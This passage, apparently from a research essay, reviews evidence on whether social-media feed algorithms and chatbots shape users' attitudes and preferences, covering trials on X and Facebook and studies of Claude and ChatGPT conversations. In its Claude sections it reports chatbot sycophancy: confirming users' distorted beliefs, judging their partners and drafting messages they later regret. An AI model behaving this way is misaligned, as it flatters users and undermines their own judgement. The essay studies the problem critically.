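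The preprint *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024) describes two parallel trials, each with its own control group. One moved hostile posts far down the feed, and the other added hostile posts that matched the user's own leaning. Participants used their ordinary feed for three days, and the changes then lasted seven days. Of the 1,662 people who qualified, 1,256 (76%) finished, 727 in the first trial and 529 in the second. The researchers found no evidence that the changes affected who dropped out.

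Hostile posts made up about 10.6% of people's feeds before the trials changed them. The first trial reduced exposure to these posts by 91% compared with its control group, and the second increased it by 23%. The day after the trials ended, participants rated their feelings toward the opposing party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Less exposure made these ratings 2.11 points warmer (95% interval 0.15 to 4.06), and more exposure made them 2.48 points colder (0.17 to 4.79). Northeastern University's article about the published version also gives a rounded figure of two points in each direction.

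Both intervals come close to zero, so either trial alone would be fairly weak evidence. Together they are more convincing, because they moved ratings in opposite directions, as the researchers had predicted. It is less clear why the effects were about equally large, when the first trial moved an average of 85 hostile posts a day down each person's feed and the second added only 11. Adding a few posts may have as much influence as moving many down, but the estimates are too imprecise to tell.

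Piccardi and colleagues say the effects are as large as about three years' change in how Americans feel about the opposing party, but a survey taken one day later can't show whether they last. In short surveys inside the feed, people who saw fewer hostile posts reported about 5 points less anger (out of 100), and people who saw more reported about 5 points more. The later survey found no significant effect on emotions. The change in warmth could be partly a change in mood, or in beliefs about what the other party's supporters are like. It does not show that anyone came to want different policies or content.

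Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on time spent, visits, reposts or likes, and suggest that any effect would be small. For reposts, this claim seems too strong. People who saw more hostile posts reposted 1.07% of posts, compared with 0.52% in the control group. The test couldn't distinguish this doubling from chance, so it doesn't rule out a large effect.

### Switching X's own algorithm on and off

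*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on X's ordinary algorithm, run without the company's help. In the summer of 2023, X users could choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed. The researchers randomly assigned US users to one of the two and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The main sample is the 4,965 people who completed the final survey.

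Before the trial, 76% of participants had used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one. Gauthier and colleagues could therefore measure the effect of switching the algorithm on (among 1,206 people) and off (among 3,759). The dropout rate was 22.7% among people who had to switch feeds and 20.9% among those who didn't. The researchers report that selective dropout does not explain their results. About 85% of participants said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time, and the estimates include those who hadn't.

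The algorithmic feed contained more conservative posts and fewer posts from traditional news outlets. The table shows how people who switched feeds differed from those who did not, in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Uses X at least as much as before | +5.2 (0.7 to 9.7) | -1.6 |
| Prioritises issues important to Republicans | +4.7 (0.7 to 8.7) | +0.9 |
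| Considers the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 (0.8 to 10.2) | -1.0 |
| Has a negative view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 (1.8 to 13.0) | -0.8 |
| Follows any conservative account | +3.7 (0.5 to 7.0) | +0.2 |
| Follows any political activist account | +2.3 (-0.1 to 4.8) | -0.7 |

None of the effects of switching off was statistically significant. Switching on also moved an overall index of views on policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction (0.04 to 0.21). Neither change affected which party people identified with or how they felt about the opposing party.

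Of these outcomes, policy priorities come closest to a preference in the strict sense, because people ranked policy areas against one another. But someone who sees many posts about crime may rank it higher because she now believes there is more crime. In its summary of the study, the University of St.Gallen suggests that opinions on current issues change more easily than party identity, which may take longer than a few weeks to shift.

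These results conflict less with the Facebook trials than they might appear to. An effect of 0.12 standard deviations is at the edge of what Nyhan and colleagues could rule out. Their main measures also recorded whether people moved toward their own side. If a feed moved everyone to the right, conservatives would become more consistent and liberals less so, and the two changes could cancel out in the average. The researchers found no difference in effects by ideology, but their trial, like switching off the algorithm, reduced something people were already seeing.

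### Is the effect of switching on really longer-lasting?

Gauthier and colleagues argue that switching the algorithm off has little effect because people still follow the conservative activists they discovered while it was on. A chronological feed shows posts from followed accounts, so those activists' posts continue to appear.

The lists of accounts that participants followed support part of this explanation. Among participants who shared their account names, 11.7% of those who switched the algorithm on followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Long-standing users of the algorithm who switched it off did not follow fewer conservative accounts than those who kept it.

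However, the comparison between switching the algorithm on and switching it off was not randomised, because people had chosen their original feeds themselves. The 24% on the chronological feed had moved away from X's default. People who turn off default features can differ from other users in ways that are hard to measure, as Milli and colleagues found on Twitter. They may respond more strongly to any change of feed. Many of those on the chronological feed had probably also used the algorithm before the experiment.

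The difference between the two effects is also uncertain. For the Zelensky question, the effects were 7.4 points one way and 0.8 the other, a difference in size of 6.6 points. A rough calculation from the published figures gives a margin of error of about 6.4 points, so the difference is probably real for this question but only just distinguishable from chance.

Suppose it is real, and Ines switches to the algorithmic feed in July, follows an activist she finds there, and switches back in September. In December she is still more conservative than she would have been without the switch. Her views may have changed for good over the summer, or the activist's posts may still be influencing her, in which case the effect might fade if she unfollowed him. The trial can't distinguish these possibilities because its final survey took place while people were still supposed to be on their assigned feeds,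 so it never measured the attitudes of anyone who had switched the algorithm on and then off again.

Following the activist isn't clear evidence of a new taste either. Ines may have always liked such accounts but not known about this one.

New follows also seem too rare to explain all of the change in opinion during the trial. Switching on the algorithm led an extra 3.7 people in 100 to follow any conservative account, and an extra 7.4 in 100 to view Zelensky negatively. Even if every one of those extra followers had changed their mind about Zelensky, they would account for only half the rise. The rest could have come from people who added to the conservative accounts they already followed, or directly from posts the algorithm showed. This comparison is rough because both figures have wide intervals and fewer than half of the participants shared their account names.

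### Years of earlier use

A trial that removes a feature may find no effect even if introducing that feature changed people a great deal, because the change can persist after the feature is gone. This dependence on past states is called *hysteresis*. If an adult has used Facebook for ten years, for example, three months with a different feed may not undo the effects of that use. In *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025) compare this to studying a language app by asking long-time users to stop for a week. They would forget very little, even if the app had taught them most of what they knew.

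Nyhan and colleagues found no sign that the effect depended on how many years people had been on Facebook, which counts a little against this explanation. But the trial included only adults who already had accounts, so it can't show what a feed does to a 14-year-old, or in the first weeks after someone joins.

Effects can also change direction over time. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that a two-week trial of giving up smoking would find irritability and weight gain but miss the health benefits. Similarly, a new feed may annoy people at first and influence them only later, or the recommender may gradually adapt to their reactions. Experiments that last a week on X or 23 minutes on a copy of YouTube give little information about either process.

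### Effects that spread to other people

These trials assigned individuals to feeds, while nearly all of their friends kept the ordinary one. Suppose a new feed changes a user's own score by $d$, and would change it by a further $s$ if all of her friends had it too. If $T$ is 1 for people with the new feed and 0 for everyone else, and $q$ is the share of a person's friends who have it, then

$$Y = Y_0 + dT + sq$$

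In a small trial, $q$ is close to zero in both groups, so the difference between them is $d$. If the platform gave everyone the new feed, scores would change by $d + s$. With $d = 0.2$ and $s = 0.6$, the trial would measure only a quarter of the full effect. If $s$ were negative, the trial would overstate the effect or even get its direction wrong.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite a Facebook experiment that let people announce that they had voted and see how many others had done so. It produced about 60,000 extra votes directly and another 280,000 through friends. Counting only the direct effect would have missed more than four fifths of the total.

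The same problem affects experiments with chronological feeds. When Guess and colleagues removed the algorithm from someone's feed, her friends still found posts through it and reshared them, so the algorithm still partly determined what she saw. This makes the treated and control groups more alike and probably pushes the estimated effect toward zero.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues conclude that many null results from trials that randomise individuals may be artefacts of the design. A null result for individuals therefore doesn't prove that a platform has no effect on society. But their conclusion isn't evidence that any missed effect is large, and they acknowledge that these trials can also overestimate effects. Both trials on X randomised individuals and still found effects, so the design can detect at least some.

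Small trials also hardly change what people post, because moving hostile posts down the feeds of a few hundred people gives nobody much reason to write fewer of them. If X did this for everyone, people who depend on such posts for attention might change what they write. Liu and colleagues note a similar limitation in their study, which rearranged existing videos.

Assigning whole groups of friends or communities to the same feed would capture more of these indirect effects. But it would require many more people, because a trial with 50 communities has only 50 units to compare, no matter how many members each has.

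### Who takes part

All of these trials relied on volunteers, so they don't show how other people would respond. In the trials of hostile posts, 4,293 people from one of the two recruitment companies began the screening, 1,753 installed the extension and reached X, and 798 finished. Many of the people lost early on had unsupported devices, such as phones. The remaining sample consisted of Democrats and Republicans whose feeds had at least 5% political content, and 66% were Democrats.

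For the trial of X's algorithm, the survey company YouGov contacted 13,265 people. It screened out 3,434 because they were not active on X, and many others did not consent or finish. The Facebook volunteers used the platform more than the average user and saw more like-minded content. Nyhan and colleagues weighted their survey results to match Facebook's adult users more closely, but weighting can't correct for unmeasured differences, such as how much people trust researchers.

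## Are chatbots changing their users or attracting different ones?

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) report in *Who's in Charge?* that, among the conversations users of the chatbot Claude chose to rate, those that might undermine a user's own judgement became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. They say they are uncertain why. As with the video app, Claude may have changed its users, or different people may have been using it. Different users may also have been choosing to rate their conversations.

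### One week of conversations and a year of ratings

Sharma and colleagues, some of whom work for Anthropic, Claude's developer, call people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements don't reflect their own values, or their actions don't fit those values. A transcript rarely reveals someone's values, so they measured *disempowerment potential*, whether a conversation could plausibly have one of these effects. For example, Claude might confirm a user's belief that colleagues are spying on him, declare his partner "toxic", or write a break-up message that he sends word for word.

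The study's main sample is 1.5 million conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe". Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in about 1 conversation in 1,300. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the rate was about 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development.

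One week of data can't show a trend, and Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations only for a limited time. Sharma and colleagues therefore used more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, which Anthropic keeps for longer. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

Neither dataset measures preferences directly. The closest category is value judgements, and in the December sample the researchers found no signs that anyone had adopted a judgement that wasn't their own. However, such a change would show up only if the person noticed it and said so in the same conversation. The researchers did find signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of actions that people seemed to regret or disown in 0.018%. They examined each conversation separately and did not follow users from one to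 the next, so the trend is a repeated cross-section with a different set of raters each month.

### What could have caused the rise?

Anthropic writes that it "can't pinpoint why" the rate rose. The main explanations would leave different traces in the data.

| Explanation | What changed | Data that would help to test it |
|---|---|---|
| New users | More people who were already vulnerable started using Claude | The rate among people who used Claude throughout the year |
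| Different feedback | Different people gave ratings, or people rated different conversations | The rate in a random sample of all conversations each month |
| More personal use | Existing users raised more personal matters | Each user's topics over time, while the model stayed the same |
| Changed models | Claude gave different answers to the same messages | Old and new models' answers to the same messages, or random assignment of users to models |

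Sharma and colleagues checked whether a change in topics could explain the rise. The six subject areas with the highest rates became more common in the rated conversations, but the rate also rose within those areas, so topics can't be the whole explanation. The check doesn't rule out new users or different raters as causes. For example, people who asked about relationships in December may have been more vulnerable than those who asked in January.

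It is easy to underestimate how much the share of potentially disempowering conversations depends on what else users rate. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations a month, of which 30 are potentially disempowering and 500 are complaints about wrong answers or broken code. If Claude improves and the complaints fall to 200, the potentially disempowering share rises from 3% to 4.3%, even though there are still 30 such conversations. This can also happen within a subject area, since people complain about poor relationship advice too. But the effect is limited, because the total number of rated conversations would have to halve for the share to double this way.

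The people who give feedback can also change quickly. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) reports that about half of the daily posts on Reddit's main ChatGPT forum come from people posting there for the first time, and that the average contributor has written only 1.53 posts. Claude's raters may return more often, but monthly ratings could easily come from a largely new group each time.

Signs of vulnerability, such as isolation or a mental health crisis, also increased in the rated conversations. Sharma and colleagues doubt that users' lives got steadily worse over the year. They think it more plausible that people became more comfortable talking about their difficulties, or that more vulnerable people started giving ratings. Only the first of these explanations involves a change in individual users, and they may have changed what they disclose without changing what they want.

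The main evidence that changed models caused the rise is that it roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. But the rise continued gradually over several months, so the releases alone don't explain it well. Anthropic also says that sycophancy has declined from one generation of its models to the next. This counts against the simplest version of the explanation, since sycophantic agreement was the most common way Claude might have distorted beliefs. It isn't decisive, because an average can hide what happens to a minority of users, as it did for the models trained on simulated users' feedback.

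A new model might also change who uses Claude or how they use it. Anthropic could measure the direct effect by giving old and new models the same messages and comparing their answers. To include the effects on users' behaviour, it would have to randomly assign people to different models and follow them.

### Do users prefer these conversations?

Rated conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a larger share of thumbs up than rated conversations in general. This doesn't establish that people want a chatbot to make their decisions for them, because users never saw an alternative answer, and those with strong reactions are probably more likely to rate.

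Users may also rate a conversation before they come to regret it. Conversations with signs that a user had acted against their own values on Claude's advice received a smaller share of thumbs up than average. But someone who sends a message that Claude wrote and regrets it a week later may never return to rate the conversation. Users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still gave more favourable ratings than average, perhaps because they didn't know the beliefs were false.

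If Anthropic trained models on such ratings alone, it might encourage more of the same behaviour. Sharma and colleagues tested a related question with a preference model, a program that scores possible replies during training. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and had the preference model choose among them. Giving it more replies to choose from made little difference to the share of chosen replies that were disempowering, so the preference model neither strongly favoured such replies nor discouraged them.

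### How quickly do a chatbot's users change?

ChatGPT's user base has changed so fast that new users could plausibly explain almost any trend in its use. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham et al., 2025) reports almost 350 million weekly users in November 2024, two years after launch, and more than 700 million by the end of July 2025. So roughly half of July's weekly users weren't weekly users eight months earlier, although the July figure also includes people who weren't logged in. Among users whose first names suggested a gender, about 80% had typically masculine names in the first few months after launch, compared with 48% by June 2025.

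Most of the growth in use also came from new users. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026), a study of web browsing records, finds that ChatGPT sessions per household in its sample tripled between October 2024 and July 2025. It attributes 65.5% of the growth to more households using ChatGPT, 14.9% to more sessions per user household, and 19.6% to the interaction between the two. These figures imply that the share of households using ChatGPT grew about 2.3-fold, while sessions per user household rose about 30%. Established users may have increased their use by more than 30% if newcomers used ChatGPT less than they did.

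New users seem to explain only a small part of the change in what people use ChatGPT for. Messages unrelated to work rose from 53% of the total in June 2024 to 73% a year later. Chatterji and colleagues attribute this primarily to changes within cohorts. Newer cohorts sent a larger share of non-work messages, but the share also rose in older ones. Among people who had first used ChatGPT by the end of June 2024, the non-work share stayed very close to the share for all users.

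This is good evidence that the shift wasn't mainly caused by who joined, but it doesn't show that individuals lost interest in using ChatGPT for work. Work messages more than tripled over the year, from 213 million to 716 million a day. Their share fell because non-work messages grew eightfold, from 238 million to 1.9 billion.

Some work may also have moved to products that the study doesn't cover. It excludes ChatGPT's business plans, and Chatterji and colleagues suggest that the share of requests for technical help fell partly because programmers were using OpenAI's models through other tools. A programmer who moves her coding elsewhere and still asks ChatGPT for recipes will appear to have shifted toward personal use, even if she wants the same help as before.

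The cohort figures also can't fully replace records of individuals. Chatterji and colleagues found that messages per weekly user rose over time in every cohort, which they attribute to better models and to people discovering new uses. But people who had stopped using ChatGPT don't count as weekly users, so the departure of light users could account for some of the increase. Neither of their explanations requires anyone's preferences to have changed, because better models improve users' options and discovering new uses changes their beliefs about what ChatGPT can do.

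### Following the same people

Some researchers have asked people to donate their complete ChatGPT histories, which lets the researchers follow individuals. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected 202,590 conversations from 1,252 paid volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They used a language model to label each conversation by the user's main activity: asking for information, requesting a task, or "expressing" emotions, statements or reflections.

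Among 449 long-term users, the share of conversations labelled as expressing rose by an average of 13.7 percentage points (95% interval 12.0 to 15.3) between their first three active months and their last three, which were typically 20 months apart. The share rose for 81% of these users. New users can't have caused the increase, because the comparison follows the same people over time.

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella suggest two reasons for the change. Users may have learned that sharing personal details gets them more useful answers, or the models may have become more conversational and drawn out more disclosure. They say their data can't separate these two explanations.

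In their cohort comparison, however, people who started in 2022–23 and people who started in 2024 had very similar shares at the same dates, with an average gap of 2.7 points over eight quarters. If people had learned slowly from their own experience, the later group should have lagged well behind. The small gap suggests that something changed for everyone at around the same time, such as the models or popular advice on how to use them. Alternatively, newcomers may have learned within a few months and caught up.

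The "expressing" label is unreliable. When one of the researchers labelled a sample by hand, only 35% of the conversations that the language model had labelled "expressing" belonged in that category. The label covered only a few percent of conversations at the start of the study and about a fifth by the end. If the same error rate applied at the end, about 13% of all conversations were wrongly labelled "expressing". That is more than the label's total share at the start, so mislabelled conversations must have become more common too.

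Many of these mistakes seem to be ordinary requests that contain personal details. One of the researchers read 100 conversations labeled "expressing" from each country and found that nearly all included a request for information, advice or a task. For example, a user in Brazil asked about a passage of scripture, then described a religious role they were preparing for and a health condition that made it difficult. Much of the increase may therefore reflect a change in how people ask for help, which makes it weaker evidence that they had come to want emotional conversations with a chatbot.

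### Who remains in a study of long-term users?

The 449 people in this comparison came from a group of users who each had at least 30 conversations spread over at least a year, so anyone who tried ChatGPT, disliked talking to it and left is missing. This doesn't invalidate the change among those who stayed, but a typical new user may not change in the same way.

*Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) required more conversations but a shorter period of use. Its 300 donors, from the United States and four European countries, each had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. When the researchers applied the same requirement to WildChat, a public collection of conversations from another chatbot service, only 837 of its 2.6 million users (about 0.03%) met it. ChatGPT probably keeps a much larger share of its users, but the figure shows how unusual long-term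 users can be.

Health was 33% more common as a topic in donors' conversations with GPT-4o than in those with the older GPT-3.5, and mental health was 19% more common. This fits the idea that established users bring more personal matters to a chatbot. But some donors may have started only after GPT-3.5 stopped being the usual model, in which case the comparison partly reflects differences between people.

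Studies can also select people at an unusual moment. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) followed people once they had ranked among the 1,000 heaviest users of ChatGPT's voice mode on any single day. The paper acknowledges that this may bias some of the results. Suppose someone usually sends 20 messages a day but sends 200 during a bad week, which gets her into the group. When she returns to 20, her use will appear to have fallen by 90%, although her usual habits haven't changed.

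Comparing experienced and new users on the same date would introduce survivorship bias, as on Reddit. If people who enjoy confiding in a chatbot are more likely to keep using it, experienced users will confide more on average, even if nobody comes to enjoy confiding more.

### Random assignment and chosen hours

Random assignment removes these differences only between the groups that researchers assign. In a four-week trial, Fang and colleagues (2025) assigned people to different conditions but let them decide how much to use the chatbot. Comparing the conditions therefore gives experimental evidence, but comparing heavy and light users in the same trial does not.

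Suppose a trial gives 1,000 people a plain chatbot and another 1,000 a warm one that asks about their feelings. Each group contains 400 lonely people, who score 8 on a loneliness scale, and 600 others, who score 4. Neither chatbot changes anyone's score. With the plain one, 100 lonely people and 100 others become heavy users. The warm one appeals more to lonely people, so 300 of them become heavy users, along with 100 others.

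| Average loneliness | Everyone | Heavy users | Light users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 5.6 | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| Warm chatbot | 5.6 | 7.0 | 4.7 |

Comparing the two full groups correctly shows no effect. But heavy users are lonelier than light users in both groups, which could suggest that using chatbots makes people lonely. The warm chatbot also appears to harm heavy users and help light ones, when it has only changed who uses it heavily. Adjusting for how lonely people were at the start would solve the problem in this example, but real trials can't measure everything that affects how much people use a chatbot.

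To measure how the amount of chatbot use affects people, researchers would have to vary it themselves, for example by giving people different daily message limits. They would then compare the groups assigned to each limit, including people who got around it by switching to another chatbot. This might underestimate the effect of using chatbots less, but it would keep that effect separate from people's reasons for using them.

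What the trial measures also matters. Kirk and colleagues (2025) ran a month-long trial of relationship-seeking AI, meaning chatbots that try to build a personal relationship with the user. Suppose that after a month with such a chatbot, Ines feels less lonely, believes that it cares about her, and talks to it every evening. These are changes in her mood, beliefs and behaviour. To detect a change in preference, researchers could ask her to choose between an evening with the chatbot and one with a friend when both are available, then compare her choice with those of people who used a different chatbot.

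Willingness to use a chatbot again comes closer to a preference, but it also depends on beliefs. Ines may return to a sycophantic chatbot because she enjoys its praise, or because she takes its agreement with her opinions as a sign of accuracy. Researchers could tell participants like Ines that one of two chatbots tends to agree with people whether or not they are right, then let them choose. If she no longer picks the sycophantic one, her earlier choice probably rested on a mistaken belief about accuracy, but if she still picks it, she probably likes the agreement itself.

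### The user writes half of the conversation

In a feed trial, researchers can decide which posts to move up or down, and the posts exist whatever the user does. A chatbot's replies depend on what the user writes, and the user's next message depends on the reply. In symbols, if $u_t$ is the user's message at step $t$, $m_t$ is the reply, and $\theta_t$ is what the user wants and believes after reading it, then

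$$m_t = f(u_1, m_1, \dots, u_t), \qquad u_{t+1} = g(\theta_t, u_1, m_1, \dots, u_t, m_t)$$

Here $f$ describes how the chatbot answers, and $g$ describes how the person continues. A reply influences the person if it changes $\theta$. But the reply also affects the next message directly, because people respond to what they just read.

Suppose Ines asks a chatbot why the newspapers are ignoring a story about her mayor. The chatbot accepts that they are ignoring it and suggests some reasons. She then asks who is protecting him, which is a more suspicious question than her first. The reply may have made her more suspicious, or she may have suspected a cover-up from the start and begun with a milder question. These explanations are harder to tell apart here than on the video app, where choosing a clip and being influenced by it are separate events, because Ines's suspicion helped to produce the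 reply that may have increased it.

When the Claude conversations had potential for distorted beliefs, it usually grew as users asked for confirmation and built on Claude's answers. Potential for distorted value judgements and actions more often stayed at the same level. Anthropic concludes that the problem comes from "people voluntarily ceding" their agency and Claude going along with it, not from Claude pushing them. The transcripts show that people asked for this kind of help, but they don't show what those people would have done if Claude had questioned their assumptions. Anthropic's description of a feedback loop, in the same article, fits the evidence better.

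Chatbots also suggest what to talk about next. Karnam and colleagues found that people followed a suggestion from ChatGPT in 18.3% of exchanges and ignored a suggestion in 24.6%. The rest contained no suggestion, so people followed about 43% of the suggestions they received. Over the study period, the share of conversations in which someone followed at least one suggestion rose from about 11% to almost 50%.

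More suggestions or longer conversations could produce this increase even if users were no more willing to follow each suggestion. Someone with a 43% chance of following each suggestion has about an 81% chance of following at least one in a conversation with three. To check whether people became easier to steer, researchers would need to know how often they followed each suggestion at different dates, and whether the suggestions had become more relevant.

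It is also harder to work out what would have happened with a different chatbot. The bots that copied real people's YouTube histories could watch the same videos as the original viewers, because a video is the same whoever watches it. But a chatbot user's later messages may answer questions that another model would never have asked. Researchers can give two models the same conversation up to a certain point and compare their next replies, but they can't simply reuse the user's later messages after that.

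A better test would randomise replies within real conversations. When Ines asks about the newspapers, the chatbot could be randomly assigned either to accept her assumption or to ask how she knows that they are ignoring the story. With enough people in similar conversations, the average difference between the two groups' next messages would show the effect of that reply. The conversations would then diverge, so researchers would need a survey some weeks later to find out whether any effect on beliefs or preferences had lasted.

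Researchers running such an experiment would also have to identify the people it might affect. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella report that *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, which includes a randomised trial and usage data, found emotional use concentrated among a small subset of users. If a trial gave some people a more agreeable chatbot, the average result could hide a large effect on this subset, as it could in the feed trials.

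To study people who discuss personal matters, it would be safer for researchers to select those who had already done so before the trial, and then assign them to different chatbots at random. If researchers analysed only the people who did so during the trial, they could be comparing different kinds of people, because the agreeable chatbot may have encouraged more of its users to discuss such matters.
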